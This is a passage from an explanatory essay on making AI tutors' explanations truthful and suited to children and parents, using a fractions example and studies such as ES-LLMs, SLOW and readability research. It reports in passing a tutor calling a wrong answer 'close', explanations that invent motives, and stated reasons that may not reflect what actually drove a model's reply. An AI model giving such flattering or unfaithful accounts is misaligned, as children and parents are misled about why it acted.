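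The record doesn't explain why the model wrote "bottom numbers" instead of "denominators". One of Kadir's reviewers praised the tutor for switching to a pizza analogy when a pupil was stuck. A rule can account for the extra help, but no rule in the paper determines the choice of pizza. The model also receives the mastery estimate, the number of tries and parts of the conversation, any of which could affect its tone.

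The model could also fail to follow the orchestrator's decision. If the orchestrator chose a small hint and the model gave away the answer, the record would accurately show the decision but not what the girl read. Kadir reports no direct test of whether the wording matched the decisions. A company could test this by having teachers label the move in each reply without seeing the records, then comparing their labels with the stored moves.

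### What reviewers and simulated pupils showed

Kadir compared ES-LLMs with a tutor that used the same language model both to decide and to write. Six educators and educational researchers read 24 pairs of dialogues about middle-school maths without knowing which tutor was which. They preferred ES-LLMs in 132 of 144 comparisons (91.7%) and the other tutor in 10, with two ties. For trust and explainability, they gave ES-LLMs an average of 4.67 out of 5 and the other tutor 2.80.

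In these ratings, adults found the transcripts clearer and better taught. A reviewer can't tell from a transcript which rule caused a reply, so the case that the explanations are true rests on the design. One reviewer did catch the ordinary tutor calling a completely wrong answer "close," which is the same false comfort as "I could see you were nearly there."

Kadir also ran 2,400 simulations, 600 for each of four types of simulated pupil. ES-LLMs always followed the rule that a pupil must try before getting a hint, while the other tutor did so 62.4% of the time. The code makes breaking the rule impossible, so the perfect score is only a check for bugs. Kadir acknowledges that the other tutor might have done better with better prompting.

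The simulated pupils gained more mastery with the ordinary tutor (0.70) than with ES-LLMs (0.40). The ordinary tutor gave an average of 6.8 hints per dialogue, compared with 0.44 from ES-LLMs. Kadir calls this the "Mastery Gain Paradox" and argues that too much help inflated the pupils' performance. That may be right, but the simulation had no later test without hints, so it can't separate inflated gains from real ones. A family using a tutor like ES-LLMs would get a true explanation of the rule behind a response, but the rule might not help their child.

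It is unclear whether Kadir intends children to see the reasons. The interface can display a "HINT DENIED" label with the words "I need to see you try first", and the paper presents this as feedback for learners. But elsewhere it describes the labels as a debugging aid that real students would not see.

### Showing the diagnosis

Rules work well for counting wrong tries but are harder to write for everything a child might type. In *SLOW* (Wei, Li and Jiang, 2026), a language model makes the diagnosis and the system shows its working. The system first picks out evidence of what the pupil knows and feels. It assigns one of four levels of knowledge, from "unknown" to "learned", and checks that choice by predicting what a pupil at a different level would have written. Then it drafts several replies, predicts how each would affect the pupil's mood, and chooses a strategy.

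In one example, a pupil has trouble remembering the order of historical events. The display shows that the system first rated the pupil's knowledge as "unknown", then raised it to "insufficiently known" after finding unstructured fragments of knowledge. It also shows that the system considered guiding questions but rejected them because it predicted they would make the pupil anxious. The system instead supplied a few dates as anchors.

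A parent could learn a lot from such a display if it were accurate. Wei and colleagues say that it exposes the assumptions that shape the reply, unlike reasons invented afterwards. SLOW produces the diagnosis before the reply, but a model can write a diagnosis that then has little effect on what it replies.

Wei and colleagues tested the parts of SLOW by removing them. Two experts and a language model scored its replies to 100 prepared messages from across the school years, 20 of them about maths. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, the full system scored 83.0 out of 100, compared with 73.0 without the check on the diagnosis and 77.2 without the mood prediction. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, SLOW scored 79.6, while a system that used about as much computing to draft and revise scored 71.2. So the extra computing alone doesn't explain SLOW's advantage.

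Removing a whole stage shows that the stage improves replies on average, but it doesn't show that a different diagnosis would have changed the reply to the history pupil, which is what someone reading the display would assume.

Research on language-model tutors has the same gap. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies and argue that building a component doesn't show that it works or that its output affects later stages. Only 20 of the studies included an explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge or state, and 14 of those used it to choose a later action. Only nine combined such an estimate, an action based on it, an explicit teaching policy and a measured result for the learner or the task. They also cite Borchers and Shou (2025), who found that language models responded only weakly to information about pupils' errors that should have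 changed how the models taught.

The 88 studies include ES-LLMs but not SLOW. Adak and colleagues credit ES-LLMs with a teaching policy but not with a learner estimate that affects its actions. This seems harsh, since Kadir describes a rule that moves a pupil on when estimated mastery passes 95%. But Adak and colleagues counted unclear cases as absent, and Kadir didn't test how changing the estimate affected the tutor's moves.

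### Changing one line of the record

Adak and colleagues recommend testing this link by removing the learner estimate or changing it under controlled conditions. In the fractions case, a company could take a saved lesson, change the recorded diagnosis from "does not use a common denominator" to "slip in addition", and generate the hint again. Everything else would have to stay the same, including the pupil's message, the earlier conversation, any prediction about her mood, and the model and its settings. If the diagnosis affects the hint, the tutor should now ask her to check her adding instead of asking about the bottom numbers.

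The girl's own answer, 4/6, is a poor choice for this test because it contains no slip in addition, and a model that can see the sum may ignore a false diagnosis, just as it may ignore an altered chain of thought.

An answer of 4/4 would work better because either diagnosis could explain it. A pupil who doesn't convert 1/2 into quarters might add 3 and 1 and keep the 4 underneath. A pupil who correctly converts it to 2/4 might add 3 and 2 wrongly and get 4/4 as well. The company would also need to remove any evidence for the original diagnosis quoted in the record, or the model would receive contradictory information.

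Because replies vary, the company should generate perhaps 50 hints with each diagnosis. Suppose 45 hints mention common denominators with the first diagnosis and only 6 do with the second. Then the diagnosis is affecting the hint, and the tutor can truthfully give it as a reason. If the numbers were 45 and 43, the diagnosis would have little effect on the hint, so displaying it would explain little. A third set of 50, with the first diagnosis reworded, would show how much the hints change when only the wording of the diagnosis does.

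A designer could make the hint depend on the diagnosis by hiding the pupil's sum from the model that writes the hint. That would make the explanation more reliable but could make the teaching worse, because the model could no longer detect a wrong diagnosis and adjust the hint.

The same test is almost trivial for a decision made by rules. Changing the number of wrong tries from one to two should make the tutor show the answer, and if it doesn't, the program has a bug.

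### Training a model to explain itself better

Another approach is to leave the decision inside the language model and train the model to explain its decisions more faithfully. This is difficult because the true reason for a decision depends on the model, so nobody has a set of correct explanations to train on.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate ones from the model's behaviour. They had a model label short texts, for example as positive or negative, and then blanked out one word at a time:

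Influence of a word = probability of the model's label with the word − probability without it

If the model gives "I hate waking up early" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and blanking out "hate" lowers that to 0.40, then "hate" has an influence of 0.55. If blanking out "early" lowers it only to 0.93, then "early" has an influence of 0.02. The researchers would therefore train the model to name "hate" as the most important word. They used 50,000 such examples for each task and style of explanation, mixed with 10,000 from the model's original training to stop it forgetting other skills.

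The researchers tested the trained model by blanking out the word it named and checking whether its label changed. On the sentiment task, the share of explanations that passed rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for a model with 13 billion adjustable numbers. When the model had to rewrite the text to change its own label, the share rose from 30.3% to 59.5%.

The trained model's pass rate of 25.5% is low partly because many texts have no single word that decides the label. Only 30.4% of the explanations that Doi and colleagues built for training passed, so the model came fairly close to what it could learn from the method.

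Training on one task only partly carried over to others. The model that learned to name important words in the sentiment task also improved by 7.2 percentage points on a sentence-pair task and by 4.4 points on a news-sorting task. Models trained on the other styles struggled with unfamiliar tasks. But learning to name an important word helped with blanking out or replacing words, which suggests the model learned something more general than one answer format. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations helped people.

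In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, and the model answers that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation should now mention "secretly", because that word changed the answer. The model earned a reward for mentioning inserted words that changed its answer and for leaving out those that didn't.

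Cheah and colleagues scored two models, each with about 8 billion adjustable numbers, on how closely mentioning the inserted words correlated with being influenced by them. A score of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match. Suppose 50 insertions change a model's answer and 50 don't, and the model mentions 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The model is right in 80 of the 100 cases, and its score is 0.6.

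After training, the models scored 0.536 and 0.404 on inserted words, up from near zero. If their errors were evenly split, they were right about 77% and 70% of the time. They scored higher, at 0.664 and 0.607, when the insertion was an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." The paper reports the same two figures for another training method, which taught models only to answer yes or no about whether an insertion had mattered. One set could be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

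The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. One model trained on inserted words scored 0.178 on opinions, equivalent to being right about 59% of the time when guessing would give 50%. The other model showed no such effect, and neither did training in the opposite direction. The researchers recorded which insertions mattered before training and didn't update the list as the model changed, so the model may have learned to describe what influenced it before training.

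This suggests that a tutoring company should train its tutor on influences the company already suspects. It could add the test line about the girl's brother to some lessons, and reward the tutor for mentioning him only when the line had changed the hint. But the tutor might still fail to disclose the effect of a child's name or spelling if nobody had thought to include those in the training. And once the company knew that the line about the brother affected the hints, removing the effect would be better than teaching the tutor to disclose it.

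### Pointing to a page

The last approach is to cite the material behind a reply. Adak and colleagues describe tutors that search course materials and base their answers on what they find. The software typically adds the relevant passages to the text that the model receives. A tutor might then tell the girl, "This comes from page 42 of your textbook."

If page 42 of the textbook has the rule that fractions need the same bottom number before they can be added, a student and her father can confirm that 4/6 is wrong without trusting the tutor. No other kind of explanation is as easy for a family to check. But they can't learn from the textbook why the tutor asked a question instead of showing the answer, unless the book also contains the teaching policy.

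A citation can also point to a page that has the mathematics right but wasn't the source of the answer. Some software can write the answer first and then search for a page that agrees with it, so the page can't have caused the answer. A model can also write a page number itself, whether or not it has read the page. Or the software may list every passage it supplied to the model, including those that made no difference. A log of the supplied passages is better evidence than a page number written by the model, because it at least proves that the page was available.

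Changing the page would help show whether the model used it. If page 42 teaches fractions with coloured bars, the company could replace it with a page that uses a clock, where three quarters of an hour plus half an hour makes 75 minutes. If the hints switch from bars to clocks, the page is shaping them. If the tutor asks the same question about bottom numbers in both cases, the page probably didn't produce that question, since the model could have learned the same method during its original training. The page may still be a good place to send the girl.

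Adak and colleagues recommend assessing separately whether a tutor finds the right material, interprets it correctly and teaches well with it. A tutor could cite the correct page on common denominators and still misread it, or copy out the full solution when the girl needed a small hint.

### Choosing between the designs

The four designs answer different questions from the girl and her father, and they cost different things.

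| Design | What it can explain | Main cost | Flexibility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules choose the move | The tutoring move and the pupil data behind it | Staff to write and maintain the rules | The tutor can't make exceptions that nobody wrote |
| The tutor displays its diagnosis | The same two things, if changing the diagnosis changes the reply | 6.4 times the computing of a basic tutor in SLOW | Little, though replies may be slower |
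| Training improves self-explanations | Some influences on the tutoring move, mainly of kinds included in training | Specialist staff, computing time and access to the model's internal numbers | Little for teaching, though explanations became shorter in Cheah and colleagues' study |
| The tutor cites a page | Whether the mathematics is right | A searchable library of lesson material | The tutor may have to keep to that material |

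Rules don't have to make a tutor expensive to run. ES-LLMs used 590 tokens per turn, compared with 1,300 for the ordinary tutor, because its language model received a short summary instead of the whole conversation. Training a small model can also take fairly little computing time. Doi and colleagues needed about 43 hours on a graphics processor to prepare the examples and train their larger model once. A company that rents a commercial model may not be able to train it this way, whatever its budget.

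The loss of flexibility matters more for rules. Kadir's reviewers noticed it on sums such as 3 + 0 and 1 + 1, where the tutor added unnecessary support. A rule about two wrong tries would also apply to a child who is tired or upset, or who has already solved ten similar sums, unless the company wrote exceptions.

None of the designs explains why the model chose "notice" or "bottom numbers". Both training experiments used questions with a fixed set of answers, so they provide little evidence about how a model words a hint. This gap is probably acceptable for most families. Rules can govern when the tutor shows an answer and when it reports a child as "behind", while the language model chooses the examples and phrasing. The tutor can then honestly say that it can't reliably explain its exact wording.

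The record can also show who made each rule, if the company adds a name and date to it. Kadir went further and published the whole set of teaching rules. Most parents would never read such a file, but a father who objected to the two-tries rule could see that a person had written it and find out whom to ask about changing it.

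## Rewriting an explanation for a child's age

The decision record for the girl's sum has eight entries, including a diagnosis about common denominators and a mastery estimate that fell from 40% to 17%. Few children would read all that, so someone has to shorten it, and a shorter explanation can easily become false. One sentence generated from the record is "I can show you the answer after two wrong tries, and you have had one." If an editor cuts this to "I didn't show you the answer because you got it wrong," both facts are still in the record, but "because" is wrong, since the tutor will show her the solution after another wrong answer. "I don't show answers" is even shorter, but it will turn out to be false after her next mistake.

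The error in "I'm holding back the answer because you're still learning this" is harder to notice. The record does contain a low estimate of the pupil's skill, but the rule that blocked the answer doesn't use it and would also make a pupil with an estimate of 90% wait. An editor therefore needs to know which entries affected the tutoring move, as well as what they contain.

### One record, three ages

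The versions below assume that the company has swapped the diagnosis in saved lessons and found that the hints change too. Without that result, the company couldn't truthfully say in the two longer versions why the tutor asked about the bottom numbers.

| Age | Explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | "That was one wrong try. After two wrong tries, I can show you the answer." | The diagnosis, the mastery estimate and who made the rule |
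| 10 | "I can show you the answer after two wrong tries, and you have had one. I asked about the bottom numbers because I think you added them." | The mastery estimate, the chance that she mistyped and who made the rule |
| 14 | "The company that made this tutor set a rule that I show the answer only after two wrong tries, and you have had one. I asked about the denominators because you seem to have added them, although you may have mistyped. My estimate of your skill with fractions fell too, but that doesn't change when I show answers." | The size of the estimate, how the tutor calculated it and how the language model chose its words |

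A seven-year-old is unlikely to be adding quarters and halves, but her version of the explanation covers only the rule about tries, so it would work just as well for 8 + 5. A ten-year-old who thinks the rule is unfair may want to know who made it, so the tutor should be able to tell her if she asks.

### Leaving a cause out and making one up

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) consulted four experts in child education for *DAPIE* about how to explain things to young children. The experts suggested deciding what to omit by considering what the child needs to know and can understand. A shortened version of a tutor's reasons must also not lead her to expect something the tutor won't do. The version for age 7 meets this requirement, even though it leaves out most of the record, because a child who believes it will correctly expect the tutor to give the answer after her second mistake.

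Changing the explanation to "I wanted you to feel proud" invents a motive rather than leaving out detail. The sentence is short and kind, and a seven-year-old would know every word, but nothing in the record is about her feelings. If the tutor only leaves out the diagnosis, she can still get it by asking another question, but an invented motive gives her no reason to ask.

The guidelines that Lee and colleagues compiled from earlier research recommend giving human attributes to unfamiliar things. This is sensible advice for explaining the world, and calling a plant "thirsty" teaches a child something roughly right. But it can lead a writer to explain a tutor's response by saying the tutor "wanted" or "felt" something. That gives the child a false cause, and she may well believe it because the tutor already talks like a person.

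Language models can also invent details when they simplify text. Lee and colleagues checked 20 samples of each kind of text they generated with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They found made-up or incorrect details in 10% of the simplifications and 20% of the examples. Most of these errors were minor. Newer models may do better, but that would need testing.

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, built an automatic check for lost content. It measures what share of the original's named things, numbers and keywords survive in the new version:

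Fidelity = 0.45 × share of named things kept + 0.35 × share of numbers kept + 0.20 × share of keywords kept

The basic pass mark is 0.72, although some edits need 0.85. A rewrite that lost one of two numbers and kept everything else would score 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.825, which is above the basic mark. In the girl's case, the missing number could be the "two" in "two wrong tries". The check penalizes only missing content, even though leaving something out of a tutor's reasons may be harmless. Adding an invented reason, such as "because I wanted you to feel proud", would not lower the score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a text could change "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" and still pass.

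A company whose tutor runs on fixed rules can write most of its explanations in advance for each age group instead of rewriting them automatically. Thirty rules and three age groups would need 90 sentences, with blanks for details such as the number of tries, and a teacher could check each sentence against its rule.

### What a reading grade measures

Publishers and researchers often use a readability formula to judge whether a text suits an age group. One of the best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which Kincaid and colleagues derived in 1975 for navy personnel. It turns sentence length and word length into a US school grade:

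Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The version for age 7 has 15 words, 17 syllables and 2 sentences, so the calculation is:

Grade = 0.39 × 7.5 + 11.8 × 1.133 − 15.59 ≈ 0.7

American children start first grade at about six, so the wording looks easy enough, although the formula suits longer passages better than two sentences. The score doesn't measure whether a child has understood. The grade would still be 0.7 if the words in each sentence were reversed and the text began "Try wrong one was that". The false reason, "I wanted you to feel proud", gets 0.5, so by this measure it is slightly easier to read than the true one.

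Rewriting a sentence to lower its reading grade can remove the explanation. "I gave you a hint because you have had one wrong try" scores 1.9. Without "because", it becomes "You have had one wrong try. I gave you a hint," which scores −1.6, about three and a half grades lower, but the child has to work out that one fact led to the other. Lee and colleagues' guidelines recommend instead stating explicitly how a cause leads to its effect.

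The formula also doesn't measure what a child already knows. A seven-year-old can read "try" but may not know whether asking for a hint counts as one. "Root" and "prime" have one syllable each, and "denominator" has five, but a ten-year-old may have been using "denominator" in class all week.

### Asking a model for a grade level

A model asked to write an explanation for a particular grade may miss that level. Zhou and colleagues asked recent commercial models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, to write passages for specific grade ranges on topics such as public transport and marine ecosystems. They scored each passage by the average of four readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, and only 21% to 32% fell within the requested range. Passages for the two easiest levels tended to be too simple, while those for the three harder levels were 5.5 to 11.6 grades too difficult on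 average.

The researchers then had software score a passage, prompt the model for small edits and repeat until the score was right. This worked in 93% to 99% of cases, usually within two rounds. But the researchers judged success by the same score that guided the edits so, as Zhou and colleagues stress, the result doesn't show that people found the text easier. The lowest range was also grades 6 to 8, which is too advanced for the versions for seven- and ten-year-olds.

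In *Classroom AI*, Whang and colleagues (2026) trained six versions of GPT-4o-mini on answers sorted by grade, with the lowest version for grades 1 and 2. On average, the trained models hit the intended level 35.64 percentage points more often than models that were only given instructions. The 208 adults surveyed agreed fairly well with the intended order of difficulty. No children took part, and one adult pointed out that a young child would struggle with the concept behind a technical part of computer networking even if the explanation were clear.

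Earlier studies also found that instructions alone were unreliable. In *ELI-Why* (2025), Joshi, He and colleagues asked adults to judge whether answers to "why" questions suited elementary school, high school or graduate school. GPT-4's answers matched the intended level half the time, compared with 79% for answers the researchers had collected from the web. In *EduAdapt* (2025), Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed found that open models, which anyone can download, had particular trouble writing for grades 1 to 5. Other language models scored those answers.

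These studies mostly dealt with answers about science and other general subjects. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024), in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, came closer to a tutor's situation by asking models to explain their own decisions, such as whether a post was hateful, at four reading levels. The formulas gave different scores for the different levels, but five trained adults identified the requested level only 23.7% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%. The requested level had little effect on the models' decisions. Hsu and colleagues didn't test whether the reasons were faithful at any level, so it is unknown whether simpler reasons were less faithful.

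A model may not be reliable at checking whether its own wording suits a child's age. *RephQA* (2025) asked four open models to judge the reading level of finished health answers, and they tended to rate the answers as easier to read than they were. A tutor with the same bias could approve a sentence for a seven-year-old that is better suited to an older child.

### Easy words and untaught methods

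A text at the right reading level can still use mathematics the child has not learned. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, July 2026) describes a tutor that 12 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 9 used for 12 days while preparing for the *Zhongkao*, the exam for entry to senior high school. One pupil noticed that a solution used high-school knowledge. "After I saw that I had not learned it, I stopped reading," she said.

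Similar problems had come up when five people tested an earlier version. One lost confidence when the tutor used cotangent, a ratio from trigonometry, and another would not accept a solution until the tutor replaced vectors with junior-high methods. The Flesch-Kincaid formula would count "cot", the usual three-letter abbreviation for cotangent, as very easy.

Pupils had a practical reason to care whether a method was on the syllabus, because a correct method from outside it can lose marks in the exam. Feng and colleagues responded by labelling each solution with the topics it used and instructing the model to stay within the junior-high syllabus. These are a few incidents from a small study that didn't measure learning, and exam pressure may have made the pupils less patient than a ten-year-old practising at home. But the incidents show why a tutor needs to know what a child's class has covered.

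The same thing could happen with the girl's fractions. One way to add 3/4 and 1/2 is to multiply each top number by the other fraction's bottom number, which gives 6 and 4, and then put their sum over 4 × 2 to get 10/8, or 5/4. If the tutor said, "I gave you a hint because you didn't multiply across," she could read every word. But if her class adds fractions with coloured strips, she wouldn't know what she should have multiplied. The tutor would also be unfairly blaming her for not using a method that nobody has taught her.

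### Explaining step by step

Lee and colleagues tested a format for children who are just beginning to read. Their system, DAPIE, takes a long written answer to a question such as "How did people make languages?", splits it into sentences, simplifies each one and reads it aloud, asking fill-in-the-blank questions along the way. A child who picks the wrong word may hear an easier version, a definition or an example, depending on what she says she knows.

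Sixteen children aged 5 to 7 used DAPIE for two questions. For two others, they used a simpler version that presented the original answer one sentence at a time, with only an "Okay" button. The researchers then asked three questions about each explanation, giving two points for a correct answer and one point if the child needed two options to choose from. Children averaged 7.43 out of 12 with DAPIE and 5.13 with the simpler version, a statistically significant difference.

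For comparison with both averages, a child who guessed every answer would average 3 points. Children spent about 7 minutes with DAPIE and under 3 with the other version. DAPIE may have helped because of its questions, its easier words or the extra time, and it is unclear from the study which of these made the difference. The children answered straight away, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

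DAPIE once asked children to choose between "these", "that" and "those", then told them they were wrong if they didn't choose "these". Parents generally found such errors hard to detect. Some children thought the simpler version was more intelligent because its sentences were longer, which fits other evidence that children trust machines that sound fluent.

Kowzan (2025), in *Mowa eksplanacyjna w rozmowach dzieci z chatbotami GPT* ("Explanatory talk in children's conversations with GPT chatbots"), analysed one six-year-old's voice conversations with a chatbot. He argues that chatbots tend to end discussion of a subject with fluent but shallow answers. He recommends instructing the chatbot beforehand and having it offer several explanations instead of one. He reports that this led to more accurate explanations and more meaningful follow-up questions, and took less of an adult's time. The study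 covers only one child and uses conversations that happened to be available, so it is useful as a source of ideas but not as evidence about six-year-olds in general.

Both studies concern explanations of the world, and only part of their advice applies to a tutor explaining its own choices. Using small steps and asking questions should work for both kinds of explanation. The tutor could say, "That was one wrong try," and then ask, "How many wrong tries before I can show you the answer?" Offering several explanations is riskier when the tutor is explaining its own choices. Rain can have several true explanations at different depths, but if the tutor withheld an answer because of only one rule, a model asked for three reasons would probably have to invent two.

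### Speech, pictures and very short text

For a child who reads little, the tutor can say the age-7 version aloud and show it as a picture. The picture could have two empty circles and a closed box containing the answer. One circle fills in after each wrong try, and the box opens when both are full. This lets the child see the rule and their progress without reading. Adding a smiling face beside the box would bring back the invented feelings.

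DAPIE spoke more slowly than usual, displayed the words and read out each possible reply. Children answered by clicking, because software often misheard young children's speech. The first click on an option read it aloud again, and a second click chose it. Repetition is important when reasons are spoken, because a child can't go back over them as they could with written text.

The tutor should present pictures and words together. In Feng and colleagues' study, pupils liked diagrams that highlighted each line as the explanation reached it, but got lost when the text mentioned a point that the diagram didn't show. The tutor could therefore light up the first circle when the explanation reaches "one wrong try". Older pupils may need brevity too, like the teenagers who skipped long text and misread crowded charts.

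A child also needs an easy way to ask why. In Feng and colleagues' study, pupils opened the follow-up screen on only 14 of 140 occasions, and one said she wasn't used to typing out her question again. A seven-year-old is even less likely to type a question, so asking aloud or pressing a single "Why?" button would suit a child of that age better.

### Checking what the child has understood

Asking "Do you understand?" is a weak check because a child can say yes to get back to her game. It would be better to ask her to retell the reason, predict what the tutor will do next, or spot a false reason.

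Lee and colleagues used something close to retelling with young children. They asked open questions that required the children to recall facts from the explanation in their own words, before seeing any answer options. For the tutor's rule, an adult could ask, "Why didn't it show you the answer?" and listen for whether the child mentions the number of tries. The answer "Because I got it wrong" would show the same reversal that the editor made. But a child can repeat a sentence correctly without knowing what it means.

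Prediction makes repetition less useful. Lee and colleagues' guidelines recommend asking children for predictions, but their system didn't include this, partly because software found free answers hard to mark. As a proposal for the tutor's rule, a child could say whether it will show the answer in each of these cases:

- She has made one mistake on this sum.
- She has made two mistakes on this sum.
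- She has made one mistake on this sum and one on the last.
- She has asked for the answer without trying.

If the count starts again with each sum, only the second case should get a yes. A child who guessed would get all four right about 6% of the time. The third case is especially useful because the age-7 version doesn't say that the count starts again. If many children get it wrong, that omission is misleading them, and the company should add "on this sum" to the explanation.

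Children also spotted false reasons in Dangol and colleagues' puzzle workshops. Another proposal is to turn this task into a scored test for tutoring. A child could look at her last five sums and choose the reason that fits them, either "I show the answer after two wrong tries" or "I show the answer whenever you ask." She can find the false one by checking what the tutor did. "I wanted you to feel proud" wouldn't work in this test because it fits any five sums equally well, so she couldn't use them to tell whether it was true.

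## What guardians ask for and can use

The girl can check a tutor's stated reason against her last five sums because she did them herself, but her father didn't see them. On Friday he gets the word "behind", which summarises a week or more of work, and if he disagrees he has to challenge a judgement about his daughter. Most researchers who study parents and AI ask what parents would like to know about their children's use of it. Far fewer test whether the information helps them.

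### Twelve exchanges and 24 parents

For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. They found ten through fliers on and around a university campus and 14 through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The parents looked at up to 12 short exchanges, each with one message from a child and one reply from a chatbot. The child asks how to open a door without a key in one exchange and says "I love you" in another.

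A small OpenAI model generated both sides of these exchanges. Four other parents rated 66 of them, and the researchers chose from those that seemed realistic but divided opinion about how worrying they were.

The most common worry, raised by 20 parents, was that a child's question might reveal harmful intentions, whatever the chatbot replied. Thirteen said a reply had missed what the child meant, and seven said a reply was too complex for a child. When asked how they would change the replies, 19 parents wanted the chatbot to correct the child's understanding, for example by explaining what was wrong with a request. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support, and 16 wanted it to direct the child to a parent or another source of help.

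Parents also wanted to know about individual conversations, but most existing parental controls only let them decide whether and when a child can use a chatbot. Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Some wanted more than one of these.

These parents may want alerts less in everyday life, because the researchers had just shown them questions about hacking and starting fires. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have directed parents' attention to particular concerns. An alert would also do little for the father in the fractions case, because nothing in 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6 would trigger one. The closest thing he has to an alert is the word "behind", which already puzzles him.

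The interviewers asked how parents wanted to hear about an exchange, but didn't ask directly whether they wanted the chatbot's reasons. But the tools parents discussed, according to Driscoll and colleagues, included brief explanations of how a chatbot interpreted a child's question. An explanation for the father might be, "The tutor took 4/6 to mean that she had added the bottom numbers."

### How families supervise and share AI

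For *Building AI Literacy at Home*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) held online focus groups with 13 Chinese families, one family at a time. The participants were 13 children aged 7 to 13 and 15 parents. The researchers recruited the families through personal contacts, and all the parents had used AI before.

Some parents monitored their children's conversations with AI, partly to catch unsuitable material and partly to learn what the children were interested in or struggling with. Others preferred to check for keywords because they thought reading everything would damage the relationship. Parents also suggested that a system could list the topics instead of showing them the full conversation.

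Parents wanted AI to hold back answers until a child had tried. The girl's father might therefore approve of the two-tries rule if he knew about it. But parents differed over how much anyone needs to know about AI. One mother wanted her daughter to learn how it reasons, while another family's father said that knowing how to use it was enough.

Families also differ in how parents get involved in children's use of AI. According to an AI-written, human-reviewed summary in Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues found four approaches: teaching children about AI, restricting it, using it with them and supervising their use. In *SET-PAiREd*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2025) let 20 families with children aged 3 to 5 check and edit a language model's questions before a robot used them during story time. How parents worked with the model depended on their time, energy,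 trust in it and interest in editing. A weekly report that takes half an hour to read may suit only some of these parents, and only in weeks when they have the time and energy.

Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports a much larger survey, conducted online and by telephone in December 2025, of a nationally representative sample of 720 American parents and caregivers of 12- to 18-year-olds. 34.0% expected AI to help their child's education in the long term, and 36.2% expected it to do harm. More than a quarter chose cheating and plagiarism as their top concern. None of the six concerns in the published list was about being unable to find out why a system made a decision, so the survey can't show how much that matters to parents.

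### What has helped parents understand a report

A limited search found no experiment that tested guardians' understanding of an AI tutor's explanation. The closest evidence comes from school tests. *Evaluating Parent Comprehension of Measurement Error Information Presented in Score Reports* (Kannan, Zapata-Rivera and Bryant, 2021) randomly assigned 196 American parents to one of three versions of a maths report about an invented pupil. The first gave the score. The second added an error bar, which shows how far a score might vary, and a short note about it. The third had the same bar with a longer note.

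Parents in all three groups got almost all of the nine questions about facts in the report right. Seven other questions tested whether they understood that the score could vary. On these, parents averaged 3.2 correct answers with no note, 4.8 with the short note and 5.2 with the long one. Most of the seven were true-or-false, so a parent who guessed would have got about half right, and the group without a note did no better.

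The long note didn't lead to significantly better understanding than the short one, yet 131 of the 196 parents preferred the long one. Kannan and colleagues also describe an earlier focus group in which 11 parents ranked error bars as the least important part of a report. A company that asked parents what they wanted could therefore have written a longer note than they needed or left out the error bar.

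In one of the two scenarios, the pupil scored just below the required standard, but the error bar extended above it. A tutor could also label a child "behind" because of a difference too small to trust. The experiment supports adding a short note about uncertainty, although its data are from 2016 and it covered one annual test, whereas a tutor may update its estimate after every answer.

A parent can understand a report and still be unable to help with the mathematics. Lee and Bull's *An Open Learner Model to Help Parents Help their Children* describes Fraction Helper, which showed parents and children the software's estimate of what the child understood about fractions. Both groups found it beneficial, but some parents had misconceptions of their own. If the girl's father also adds the bottom numbers, he will see nothing wrong with 4/6. *ParaTutor* (2026) adds that parents may know a different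 method from the one the school teaches. A report on fractions should therefore include a worked example that uses the class's method.

### Three answers for the father

Suppose the tutor set 20 exercises this week. The girl opened nine and got seven right. The report counted the 11 she didn't open as exercises she couldn't do, so her score was 7 out of 20, or 35%. It labels any child below 50% as behind. If it had counted only the exercises she opened, her score would have been 7 out of 9, or 78%.

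A transcript extract would show her father the exchange about 4/6, then her second wrong answer, 4/4, and then the solution. This is good evidence of what happened with one sum. But he could read the whole week's transcript and still not find out why she is "behind", because there is no conversation about the exercises she never opened.

A chart of the learner model would make the gap easier to see. Suppose it has a bar for each of eight fraction skills. Three bars are nearly full, and the one for adding fractions with different bottom numbers is low. The other four are empty because she hasn't opened any exercises on them. If the software uses the same empty bar for "not tried" and "can't do", the chart repeats the report's mistake. Grey bars labelled "not tried yet" would fix this.

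A written summary could answer his question directly: "The report lists her as behind because she didn't open 11 of the 20 exercises, and it counts unopened exercises as ones she can't do. She got seven of the nine she opened right." The software can fill in these sentences from its records without a language model. It could add a what-if explanation: "If the report counted only the exercises she opened, it would not list her as behind."

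He may still disagree, perhaps because she did some of the missing exercises on paper. Parents in *PACEE* (2025), a study of AI support for conversations about young children's emotions, doubted whether AI could interpret their children reliably. The paper recommends letting parents question or adjust such interpretations. Storing the father's comment beside the tutor's estimate would be safer than letting him change the number, because an estimate he had changed would partly measure his opinion. Ooge and colleagues suggest that "why" explanations can help teachers talk to parents, so the girl's teacher could also help settle the disagreement.

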